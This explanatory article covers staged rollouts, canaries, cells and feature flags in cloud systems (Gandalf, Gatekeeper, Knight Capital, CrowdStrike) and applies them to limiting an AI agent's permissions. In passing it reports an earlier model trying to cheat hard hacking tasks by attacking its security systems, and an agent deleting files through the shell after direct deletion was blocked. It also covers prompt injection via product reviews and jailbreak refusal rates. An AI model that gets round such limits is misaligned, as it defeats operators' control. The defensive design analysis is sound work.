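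Staged rollout makes this possible. The same component reaches different machines on different days, so Gandalf can line up all the machines by the time since installation and see whether faults follow the component. It counts the votes in four overlapping periods after installation: one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time so far. If Vᵢ is the number of votes in period i and X is the number of vetoes, the score is:

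score = 8 × L₁ + 4 × L₂ + 2 × L₃ + L₄, where Lᵢ = ln[(Vᵢ − X + 1) / (X + 1)]

Suppose a crash hits 30 machines, and there are no vetoes. Each machine received component A half an hour before the crash and component B two days before it. A has 30 votes in all four periods and scores 15 × ln 31, or 51.5. B has votes only in the two longest periods and scores 3 × ln 31, or 10.3, so A is the more likely cause. If the same crash had also hit 20 machines in the three days before they received A, A's score would drop to −9.7.

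Gandalf also checks where the faults occur. If 100 other machines have the same crash but never received A, A was present on only 30 of 130 crashing machines, or 23%. In the published tests, Gandalf dismissed a suspect if this share was below 80%. It also gives less weight to older releases. It then decides whether to stop the leading suspect based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects. Engineers' verdicts on past releases are the training data for that last step.

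Gandalf runs two versions of the analysis. The fast one looks at faults within an hour of each installation and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The slow one covers 30 days, uses more complex methods and takes about three hours. Either can halt the release, so the slow analysis can stop a change that the fast one let through.

Li and colleagues say that most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of a rollout. But one networking software update made machines crash 24 to 72 hours after installation, because a script had missed one type of hardware. Gandalf traced the crashes to the update while it was still in a canary region. Amazon's 12-hour wait after its first wave would have ended before the first crash, although several waves might still have remained.

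Over several months of 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' programs, with 92.4% precision (the share of its alarms that were correct). Li and colleagues report 100% recall (the share of bad releases caught), by which they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage. Smaller faults could have gone unnoticed without lowering that figure.

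The Gandalf paper reports 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall for the services that manage Azure, over more than 1,200 regional deployments. The recall figure does not match the paper's own counts. Gandalf raised 39 alarms, 37 of them correct, and missed two real faults, so it caught 37 of 39 faults, a recall of about 95%. The 99.8% may be the share of all deployments without a missed fault, which would be high even for a much worse detector. Most of the paper's authors worked on Azure, and no outside group has checked the data.

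These results depend partly on engineers' adjustments. Engineers had changed the weight of 47% of the fault types, and recall fell by 73% when the researchers removed the adjustments for new types. Engineers can also overrule Gandalf. One team dismissed a stop decision in the canary regions because it thought the faults were unrelated to its update. Gandalf stopped the release again in the pilot phase, and the team then found that its update had caused the faults. According to Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps*, many Azure services now use Gandalf as a standard check on every release.

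### What the waits and boundaries cost

When a release fixes a security hole, each hour of bake time leaves customers exposed for longer. Amazon's engineers can shorten the waits for an urgent fix, but the change still goes through every step. Very senior engineers must review it, and the team watches the deployment. Microsoft can send a fix to all of Azure at once if a vulnerability is critical enough.

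In early 2018, Azure updated millions of machines quickly to protect customers from Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. For this rollout, Microsoft set Gandalf to catch as many faults as possible, even though this meant more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate them all.

Slow rollouts also leave several versions running at once. A team that releases daily and needs five days to reach every Region has about five versions in production. These versions may have to read each other's data, which was the problem at CloudKitchens. AWS teams test for this by running the new version on one machine in gamma beside the old version for up to about an hour. Some teams add another environment in which the new version works only with the production versions of other services.

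Cells cannot protect customers from a fault in something that all the cells share. If ten cells depend on one login service, they will all fail with it. The cells also share a router, which AWS describes as a single point of failure. AWS recommends keeping the router as simple as possible, with the customer map in memory so that requests still reach their cells if the administrative systems fail. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that a complicated mapping service only moves the problem into that service.

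Some of Azure's services are global, so Microsoft can't update them region by region. Instead, it updates a few copies at a time and gradually shifts traffic to them, but a faulty configuration change still took down Azure Front Door, its global network for web traffic, in October 2025. Small steps may also miss faults that arise only from the system as a whole. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, points out that even if deployment itself were perfectly safe, a new component could change how an old system behaves.

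These methods also take money and effort. AWS acknowledges that cells need duplicate infrastructure and special tools, and that small cells are harder to operate because there are more of them. *You're not ready for feature flags*, from the newsletter Good Tech Things, describes Liguori's account as sounding like science fiction to engineers at ordinary companies. It recounts how one company wanted "hands-off" deployments, stopped talking about them after about six months and never achieved them.

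### Cells for AI agents

An operator could divide an AI agent's customers in the same way. Suppose the online shop splits its 20,000 daily support conversations into 20 cells of 1,000 each. Each cell's agent has its own store of notes from past conversations and its own credentials, which give access only to that cell's customer records. Each cell has a refund limit of $2,000 a day. The shop's database and payment system must enforce these boundaries, because a malfunctioning agent may ignore its instructions.

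If an attacker tricks the agent in one cell into issuing refunds, the shop loses at most $2,000 that day. With a single set of credentials and a shared $40,000 limit, it could lose the full $40,000. The shop could also let one cell issue refunds before the others. At 1,000 conversations a day, that cell would take a little over a day to gather the roughly 1,140 conversations a simple test needs to detect a rise in errors from 2% to 4%, provided the shop had assigned customers to cells at random.

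Some failures could still affect every cell. If an attacker hides instructions in a product review that every agent reads, all 20 cells could lose their full daily limit. If the shop rents one language model for all the agents, a bad model update could affect every cell at once, unless the shop can choose the version for each cell. The agents also share the price list, so the shop would have to stop them from editing it or give each cell its own list.

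No operator seems to have published an account of running agents with a separate cell for each group of customers, but cloud companies have published similar designs. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* gives a conceptual example in which an agent checks which customer organisation a request comes from and applies rules that limit it to that organisation's data. Google Cloud's *Multi-tenant agentic AI system* suggests that a retailer could run its electronics agent and its home goods agent in separate projects, which would separate parts of the business rather than groups of customers.

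GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, uses a narrower boundary for its Copilot coding agent. According to the TianPan.co blog post *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model* (2026), the agent works in a temporary environment and can save changes only to branches (separate copies of the code) whose names begin with "copilot/", not to the main copy. A bad run therefore damages one branch that nobody else depends on, whichever customer the agent is working for.

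## Feature flags at Facebook and as switches on an AI agent's permissions

Releasing a change in waves or cells gives it to everyone whose requests reach an updated Region. A feature flag selects individual users instead, so two customers served by the same machine can get different versions. Facebook runs its launches through a flag system called Gatekeeper, and an operator can use the same kind of switch to control what an AI agent may do.

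### How Gatekeeper decides who sees a feature

Facebook's engineers put new code into production early, with the feature turned off. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Gatekeeper, the software that then turns it on. Each time a user opens Facebook, Gatekeeper checks that user against a list of rules. Each rule has a percentage and a set of conditions, which Facebook calls restraints. The conditions cover facts such as the user's country, phone model, number of friends and whether they work for Facebook. Gatekeeper turns the feature on for the stated percentage of users who meet a rule's conditions.

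Suppose the online shop writes rules like these for its new search page, and the first rule that a customer matches decides the result:

| Rule | Share who get the new page |
|---|---|
| Works for the shop | 100% |
| Lives in Canada and uses an Android phone | 5% |
| Everyone else | 0% |

An engineer widens the release by editing a number or adding a rule. A typical Facebook launch starts with the engineers who built the feature, then moves to 1%, 10% and 100% of employees, then to 5% of users in one region, and finally to 1%, 10% and 100% of the world. Facebook had hundreds of ready-made conditions by 2015, and in 2014 its engineers created or updated tens of thousands of these rule sets. They also use Gatekeeper to comply with local law. *The Billion Versions of Facebook You've Never Seen* (Harrison, 2018) transcribes a talk in which the Facebook engineer Girish Patangay said that face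 recognition worked differently in Europe for this reason.

A bad rule can cause an outage, so Facebook, like Amazon, gives rules and other settings much the same checks as code. A program validates the new value, another engineer reviews it, and automated tests run if the change affects the website. The change then goes to a canary, for example 20 servers and then a cluster of thousands. The system might check that people don't click noticeably less there than on servers with the old setting.

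The canary takes about ten minutes. The system then takes about 5 seconds to save the change in a central store, 5 more to pick it up for distribution, and 4.5 to send it to hundreds of thousands of servers. An engineer who finds a fault can therefore turn a feature off worldwide about 15 seconds after the change passes its checks. Facebook has since replaced the last stage with a system in which servers pass updates to one another. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* reports that one distributing machine can now supply about 40,000 subscribers instead of 2,500.

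### How a percentage picks its users

The simplest way to choose 5% of customers would be to keep a table of who is in. VanHaren (2024), in *Building an experimentation platform*, rejects this because every check would need a database lookup. VanHaren works for Statsig, which sells flag software. Like most such companies, Statsig calculates the answer afresh each time:

bucket = hash(flag name + user ID) mod 10,000

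The hash turns the text into a very large number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. "Mod 10,000" means the remainder after dividing by 10,000, so each customer lands in a bucket from 0 to 9,999. For a 5% release, the flag is on for buckets below 500. For 20%, it is on for buckets below 2,000. Three customers might come out like this:

| Customer | Bucket | At 5% | At 20% |
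|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 312 | on | on |
| Ben | 1,740 | off | on |
| Chloe | 8,055 | off | off |

Everyone who had the feature at 5% keeps it at 20%, because any bucket number below 500 is also below 2,000. Buckets 500 to 1,999 are added, and no customer sees the new page appear and then vanish as the release grows. The first 5% also use the new version longest, which gives faults that develop slowly the most time to show.

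The flag's name is in the hash so that each flag picks different people. Suppose the shop has 20 features in progress, each at 5%. If the shop hashed only the customer's ID, the same 5% of customers would get all 20 features and all their faults, and engineers could not tell which feature had caused a problem. With the name included, each customer gets one new feature on average, and about 36% get none (0.95^20). Statsig hashes a random string, called a salt, instead of the flag's name, while LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* describes a hash that includes both the name and a salt, with 100,000 buckets.

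If the shop drops a flag from 50% to zero to fix a bug and then returns to 50%, the same customers get the feature again. Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* notes that this holds only if engineers reuse the same rule, since a new rule gets a new salt. Showing the feature to the same customers helps engineers check that the fix works for the people who had the problem, but it is bad for an experiment because those people have already formed an opinion. For experiments, Statsig therefore assigns buckets at random, and Facebook divides its users into about 10,000 segments so that engineers can choose ones that haven't seen earlier versions. By contrast, Optimizely's *How bucketing works* warns that lowering and then raising the traffic to a live experiment can move users to a different version.

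All of this depends on a stable ID. In Cloudflare's flag software, a check without one gets a random bucket every time, so the same person may see the feature on one click and lose it on the next. Statsig treats an empty ID like any other, so all requests with an empty ID share one bucket, and the feature is on for all of them or none. In LaunchDarkly, if a rule splits users 50/50 and a request identifies only a device, the device gets the first listed version with a share above zero, which may be the new one. An operator who thinks a feature is at 50% could have it on for every device that reaches the rule.

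### The cost of old flags

Every flag adds a second path through the code, which stays until somebody deletes it. Ten on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Old flags also use computing power. In 2015, Facebook's servers made billions of Gatekeeper checks per second, which took up a significant share of its web servers' processor time. Tang and colleagues thought this was worthwhile because it let engineers try out features quickly, but a flag that has been at 100% for two years no longer offers that benefit.

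Engineers call this burden flag debt. The worst case is when somebody turns on an old flag by accident or uses it for something new, as the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012 when it reused a flag that still activated abandoned code. Flag debt is harder to clear in phone apps because some people never update them. Patangay showed a graph of Facebook's Android versions that included builds many years old, and said that a bad experiment in one of them would linger "until the end of time".

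The shop can limit the debt by giving each flag an owner and an expiry date when an engineer creates it. The expiry date matters more for flags that control an agent's permissions. If the shop raises its agent's refund limit for a holiday weekend and nobody lowers it again, customers won't complain, so the shop may not notice until the agent misuses the higher limit.

### What an operator can switch on an agent

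Six settings of the shop's support agent could each have a flag. The system prompt in the table is the instructions that the operator gives the model before every conversation.

| Setting | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The current one | A newer one |
| System prompt | Short answers about orders | Adds instructions for refunds |
| Tools | Look up orders, draft replies | Also send replies and issue refunds |
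| Spending limit | $0 | $50 per refund |
| Approval | Staff approve every reply | Staff approve only refunds over $20 |
| Customers served | 1% | 20% |

The tools, spending and approval rows set the agent's permissions, and the last row sets its reach. A new model or prompt can change how the agent uses all its existing permissions, even if the other rows stay the same. The shop would therefore do well to release a new model to 1% of customers, as if it were a new agent.

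Separate flags let an operator use a capable model without giving it much freedom. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-level scale, and that rating caps its autonomy. They then move down from that level until the risk is acceptable. At level 2, the agent only gives advice. At level 3, it can act if a human approves the action or if the action can be undone or offset. At level 4, it pursues a goal without step-by-step supervision. The company can raise or lower the level later without rating the agent again. Zheng and colleagues expect most uses to stay at level 3 or below. They describe one agent that ExxonMobil deliberately held below its rating, but one case at one company is little evidence that the procedure prevents harm.

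*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at Zup, a Brazilian software company, where developers choose between two modes. In approval mode, the agent reads files freely, but the developer must confirm every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In autonomous mode, it works with few interruptions. Most developers began in approval mode and switched as they grew more confident. Pinto and colleagues consider this essential to the agent's adoption, but they don't report how many errors occurred in each mode, so developers may have switched too soon.

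### When the software checks a permission

An agent may run for minutes or hours, and its software can check the flags once at the start or before each tool call. Suppose the shop has ten agents working through a backlog of complaints. Each issues 30 refunds an hour, averaging $20, and has two hours left to run. An engineer finds that the refunds are wrong and turns the flag off. If the software checked the flag only at the start, the agents issue 600 more refunds, worth $12,000. If it checks before each refund and the change takes 15 seconds to arrive, they issue one or two more in total.

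Checking permissions at every call adds very little delay. Flag software usually keeps the rules in memory, and Statsig says a check takes under a millisecond, while a language model typically takes seconds to decide on its next step. But a permission may disappear halfway through a task. An agent might cancel a customer's order and then lose permission to refund the money, so the software needs to hand unfinished cases to staff.

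The model version and the prompt are better fixed at the start of a run. If they change mid-run, the run belongs to neither the canary nor the control, and an engineer reading the record can't tell which version caused a mistake. A permission that the operator adds during a run can also wait until the next one. So an agent may take an action only if the flag for that action was on when the run began and is still on.

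Checks at every call also need that stable ID. If the software drew a new random bucket each time, an agent with a 5% chance of permission could get it by retrying, with a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. The shop should use the customer's ID for flags about customers. If each run had its own ID, a customer who didn't get a refund in one conversation could start another and draw again.

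### When the flag service is down

The operator of a flag system has to decide in advance what happens if it breaks. Each of Facebook's servers keeps its latest settings on disk, so the website keeps working even if the whole distribution system fails. Spotify's *Feature Flags* recommends calculating flags inside the application for the same reason. Relying on saved settings suits a search page, for which yesterday's setting is nearly always good enough.

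For a permission, the last known setting may be the dangerous one. If the flag service fails just before an engineer turns refunds off, the agents keep issuing them because their stored setting is still "on". The software can instead fail closed, so that the agent loses any permission the software can't confirm. The shop could let a stored "on" count for five minutes and then treat it as off. In a longer outage, the agent would go back to drafting replies, which would take up some staff time.

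Some permissions should fail open. For example, an agent that can pass customers to a human should keep that ability whatever happens to the flags. A flag's wording also matters, because many programs treat a missing value as "false". In those programs, a flag called "refunds allowed" fails closed, while one called "refunds blocked" fails open.

### Whether code or the prompt enforces it

As with the refund limits on the shop's cells, only a block in the payment system still prevents refunds if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Adding a line to the prompt, such as "do not issue refunds", is the quickest way to take away the permission, but the model may not follow it.

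Zup restricts its agent through both prompt instructions and software controls. The prompt tells the agent to read a file before editing it, so that it doesn't rewrite code that no longer exists. This rule appears only in the prompt, and Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the model following it. Shell commands can delete a developer's work, so Zup built controls for them into the software. Administrators can block the shell tool or list forbidden commands in a configuration file.

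Even a rule in code can miss other ways of doing what it forbids. When Zup blocked the agent from deleting files directly, the agent could still delete them through the shell. A flag on one tool controls only that tool, so an operator has to find every tool that can produce the same result. To block refunds, the shop might also have to block discount codes, store credit and edits to an order's price.

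Compliance with a written limit also varies between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement about its model GPT-6 Astra, describes tests in which a model was given very hard or impossible hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests in simulation, without its usual safeguards, so the figures don't describe normal use. Still, a prompt rule that one model follows may fail when the operator switches to another, while a limit in the payment system will not.

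Even when code enforces a limit, it is still useful to state the limit in the prompt. An agent that hasn't been told refunds are off may promise one to a customer and then fail to deliver it.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Operators often take prompts less seriously than code because prompts are only text. Two failures of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, came from changes to its instructions. In May 2025, Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user received them after asking about a baseball player's salary. The remarks stopped within a few hours.

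VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints xAI's explanation that somebody changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person bypassed xAI's review process for prompts. In February, Grok had briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI co-founder blamed that incident, too, on an employee's unapproved change.

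After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and have people monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures help before a change and after it has gone wrong, but none of them gives a new prompt to a small share of users first.

On the night of 7 July, Grok failed again. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's finding that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought back old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. *Groks instructies*, a repost of xAI's statement, adds that the fault was independent of the language model and made Grok susceptible to what people had posted on X, including extremist views. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline. Carefully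 reviewing the current prompt would not have been enough, because the fault came from code that nobody had deleted, which is something like flag debt.

If xAI had sent the update to 1% of Grok's replies, 16 hours would have done about as much harm as 10 minutes at full scale. Someone would still have had to notice the problem, and a canary check that counted failed requests would have missed it because Grok was answering promptly. Comparing the topics of the replies would have easily revealed the May fault. If a tenth of the canary's replies mentioned South Africa and almost none of the control's did, 100 replies from each would have been more than enough to detect the difference.

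A canary helps only if every change has to pass through it. Whoever bypassed xAI's review in May might have bypassed a canary too. The production system can prevent this by loading prompts only from the release pipeline, so that no one can edit the live text directly.

### Astra's access by type of customer

OpenAI's release plan for GPT-6 Astra opened a capability according to who the user was. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI planned to release Astra anyway, with different limits for different customers:

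| Customer | Access to Astra's cyber abilities |
|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Astra refuses a broader range of requests |
| Ordinary users | Standard safeguards |
| Members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for cyber defenders | Advanced defensive work, after the first tests |
| A small group of "alpha testers" | Advanced work from the start |

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but declined to name the organisations. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

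These tiers work like Gatekeeper's rules with every percentage set to 0 or 100, and there is good reason to leave out the random sample. Suppose 200 people among ten million users would use Astra for an attack. A random 1% of users would include two of them on average, and at least one with 87% probability. One attacker with the full abilities might be enough to cause a disaster, so exposing fewer users would not reduce the harm proportionally. Vetting can keep the share of attackers far lower than random selection would. The drawback is that vetted defenders behave differently from other users. Their work can show OpenAI where Astra refuses legitimate requests, but little about how a criminal would try to trick the model.

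OpenAI can't enforce these limits as firmly as the shop enforces its refund limit. The shop can withhold the refund tool, but Astra's knowledge of hacking is part of the model that every customer uses. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs separate programs that detect misuse, and monitors accounts, but each of these safeguards is imperfect. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The other safeguards have to stop the remaining 8.5%, and real attackers will try prompts that the tests didn't include.

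Stricter limits also hinder the people who defend systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that AI models were refusing requests from many defenders at high rates. OpenAI had responded with a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for vetted defenders. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the company designed it to refuse less often when a request could serve either attack or defence. With a separate model, the operator doesn't have to loosen the safeguards on the one that everybody uses, but does have to test and maintain two models.

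OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. If the program that watches for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If the task was sent through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, it stops. A company that builds its own agent on Astra therefore has to plan for tasks that end partway through, with some actions already taken.

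## Outages in which staging or rollback failed

Facebook tests a new setting on a canary before sending it to all its servers. Many companies are less careful with settings and data than with code. Five large outages between 2012 and 2025 show how a harmful change can get past the stages of a rollout, and why undoing it can be slow or make things worse.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

The trading firm Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written code for it in SMARS, the program that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what happened.

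The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's engineers reused Power Peg's flag for the new feature. An order carrying the flag went to the new programme on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on servers with the old code.

Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but released the feature to everyone at once when the exchange's programme began. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The staged installation gave no warning, presumably because no customer could use the feature until the programme began.

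The first orders arrived before the market opened on 1 August, and from about 8:01 a Knight system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked this in 2005 and had not retested the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

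Knight's engineers then rolled back the new code on the seven servers that were working correctly. New orders still carried the flag, which started Power Peg on those servers too, so all eight were now faulty.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

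Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected, but no program enforced it. Staff watched a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the trades, whichever software version each server was running.

### CrowdStrike's content file

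CrowdStrike's security software includes a program on each customer's computer, called the sensor, that looks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out small files that specified which patterns the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company checked these files with a validation program but did not release them in stages.

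At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file with two new rules for Windows computers. The rules belonged to a type with 21 fields, but CrowdStrike's sensor supplied only 20 values. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

The mismatch had existed since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests and the four earlier rules of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the July rules was the first to require a specific value in that field. The validation program passed this rule because the program was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

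Staged sensor releases did not protect customers, because any online Windows computer with a sensor released since February could receive the file, even if its owner had deliberately stayed a version or two behind.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The withdrawal protected computers that came online later but did little for those that had already crashed. The sensor's driver loads early in start-up, so a computer with the bad file could crash again before it downloaded a correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported just over 97% of Windows sensors online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

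A canary would very probably have caught this fault. A canary of one computer in a thousand would have included roughly 8,000 computers, which would have started crashing as soon as Windows sent the sensor the relevant kind of message. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary and then to successive rings, with bake time between them, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. As with Amazon's and Microsoft's security fixes, staging delays protection, and customers in the last ring now wait longest.

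### Google Cloud's blank fields

On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud products began rejecting requests around the world. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks requests against customers' quotas and other policies. Google had recently released new code for it region by region. According to Google's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), no region showed a problem because the faulty part of the code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout.

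At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a new policy with blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads. Google manages quotas globally, so the databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields, so it crashed repeatedly in each region.

Google concluded in its report, which its customer Ventrata reposted, that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in staging. Google normally uses flags to turn a feature on region by region, starting with its own internal projects. This code had no flag, so it was live everywhere and waiting for data.

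Google's engineers had an off-switch for the faulty check and rolled it out within 40 minutes, but recovery took longer. According to the preliminary times in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), all regions except us-central1 had recovered by 12:48, about two hours after the outage began. Google later reported that the outage in us-central1 lasted up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

### Azure Front Door's delayed crash

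Microsoft's web traffic network, Azure Front Door, did send its configuration through stages. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe three kinds of change and how fast each one spread before the outage:

| Type of change | Speed of rollout |
|---|---|
| New versions of Front Door's software | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Shared security data, such as signatures of known attacks | Updated daily, in stages, with more than 12 hours of bake time |
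| Customers' settings | 5 to 10 minutes |

Customers' settings went first to canary sites and then to the rest of the network in growing waves. Each wave started only if errors and response times stayed within strict limits. When a rollout finished, the system saved the settings as the "last known good" copy for use in automatic rollbacks.

On 29 October 2025, a series of settings changes, processed by two versions of the control software, produced data that Front Door's servers could not handle safely. Each server loaded the new data, started using it and reported success. It then cleared the old data from memory, and a bug in that cleanup crashed the server. Every stage passed because the servers reported success before the cleanup. By the time servers started crashing, the bad data had spread around the world and into the last known good copy.

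The crash stopped the main process on each server, which then had to reload hundreds of thousands of settings, and this took about 4.5 hours. The outage lasted almost eight and a half hours, from 15:41 to 00:05 UTC, according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) reports that it disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites.

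Three weeks earlier, on 9 October, Microsoft engineers had bypassed the same safeguards. The system had blocked some faulty data at the canary sites, but the engineers did a manual cleanup outside the protected process, which let the data through to the next stage. The resulting outage reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

After the second outage, Microsoft blocked customers from changing settings for a week. Servers now finish all their processing before they report success, so this kind of fault should appear within 10 seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added stages and bake time, which lengthened a global rollout to about 45 minutes. In a later update, Microsoft expected to cut this to about 15 minutes by the end of April 2026.

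Microsoft has also added a process called Food Taster to each server. It handles no customer traffic and only serves to load new settings before the main process does, so customers are unaffected if the settings crash it. This gives every server its own canary, but only for faults that appear during loading. Food Taster would probably pass a valid setting that sends customers to the wrong website.

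Another Azure outage came from a similar premature health report. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), a temporary restriction had paused updates to a group of network gateways. When it expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed at once instead of in stages. Restarted gateways reported that they were healthy before they had recovered their settings, so the updater moved on to their backups, and some customers lost both. This time, the last known good copy worked, because the settings had not caused the fault. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts to fetch their settings, the gateways loaded their locally stored copies and reconnected.

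### Cloudflare's oversized file

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies' sites, had an outage of nearly six hours. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, called it the company's worst since 2019. According to *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. As a result, a file of bot-detection data built from that query became too large for Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, and the proxy crashed instead of handling the error.

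The permissions change caused failures two steps away from the database. A canary that watched only the database for errors would probably have missed them, because the query still returned an answer. A check in the proxy would have been better, since the proxy could have rejected any file above a certain size and kept using the previous one.

Cloudflare's list of fixes includes such a check. The company said it would treat configuration files it generates itself as cautiously as data from its users. It also plans more kill switches, which suggests that its engineers lacked a quick way to turn off the failing part. As paddo points out, engineers have to build such a switch in advance, because adding one during an outage requires the deployment they are trying to avoid.

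### Why the fast path fails

In all these outages, the fault was in code that had passed its tests or run without trouble, and new data or settings triggered it. A canary tests code only with the data that exists at the time. Google's new code passed in every region because the policy that would crash it did not exist yet, and CrowdStrike's sensor had worked for months with wildcards.

Companies have good reasons to send data quickly. A website owner who blocks an attacker wants the block to work within minutes, and quotas only make sense if every region applies the same ones. Operators who can't slow the data down can still make the program that reads it more robust. CrowdStrike has added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and Microsoft changed Front Door so that servers keep handling traffic if the main process crashes. Engineers can also test with unusual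 values, since filling a field with a wildcard barely tests that field.

These five outages can't show how often settings cause failures compared with code, because they are famous cases, not a random sample.

### Rollbacks that do harm

A code rollback restores the old code but leaves the rest of the system as it is. Knight restored its old code while customers' orders still carried the new flag. Before relying on a rollback, engineers need to test that the old version can handle whatever the new one leaves behind, including data, flags and messages in transit.

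An old state can also overwrite a newer one without anyone choosing to roll back. On 19 October 2025, AWS had an outage in the system that updates the internet addresses of its DynamoDB database service. According to paddo, two copies of the same program were running in parallel. One stalled, then resumed and applied an old plan over a newer one. The other then ran a cleanup and deleted the record that had just gone live. DynamoDB was down for nearly three hours, and other AWS services were affected for about fourteen.

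Automatic recovery can do harm if it responds to the wrong signal. On 29 September 2026, a deployment in Microsoft's Sweden Central region cleared some caches at a busy time, and traffic to a service behind Azure's AI models rose to about 20 times its normal level. The service's servers ran out of network connections. Microsoft's health check required each server to reach the database, so servers that couldn't connect restarted automatically. The remaining servers got more traffic and failed the check too. Engineers added more servers and computing power, but availability began to recover only when they removed the database from the health check, more than five and a half hours after the outage began.

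These failures don't make automatic rollback a bad idea. Stripe deployed its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, while keeping reliability above 99.999%, according to paddo. Stripe did not say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. But an operator that rolls back about three times a day will quickly find out if the procedure is broken, whereas Knight discovered the problem with its rollback during a crisis.

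Knight's case also shows the value of a separate way to stop the system, because engineers can stop it without knowing which version is at fault. The shop could use its refund flag this way while engineers work out what to restore.

### The parts of an agent that travel as data

An AI agent depends heavily on text and settings that its operator can change without deploying code. paddo lists prompts, model versions, tool definitions and settings, and says that most teams don't put any of them through a staged release, though without giving figures. Agents that keep notes between conversations also have a memory, which they change themselves. Here is how some of these parts could fail at the online shop:

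| Part | How it changes | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | An employee edits text that the next conversation loads | The edit removes the paragraph on refund approvals |
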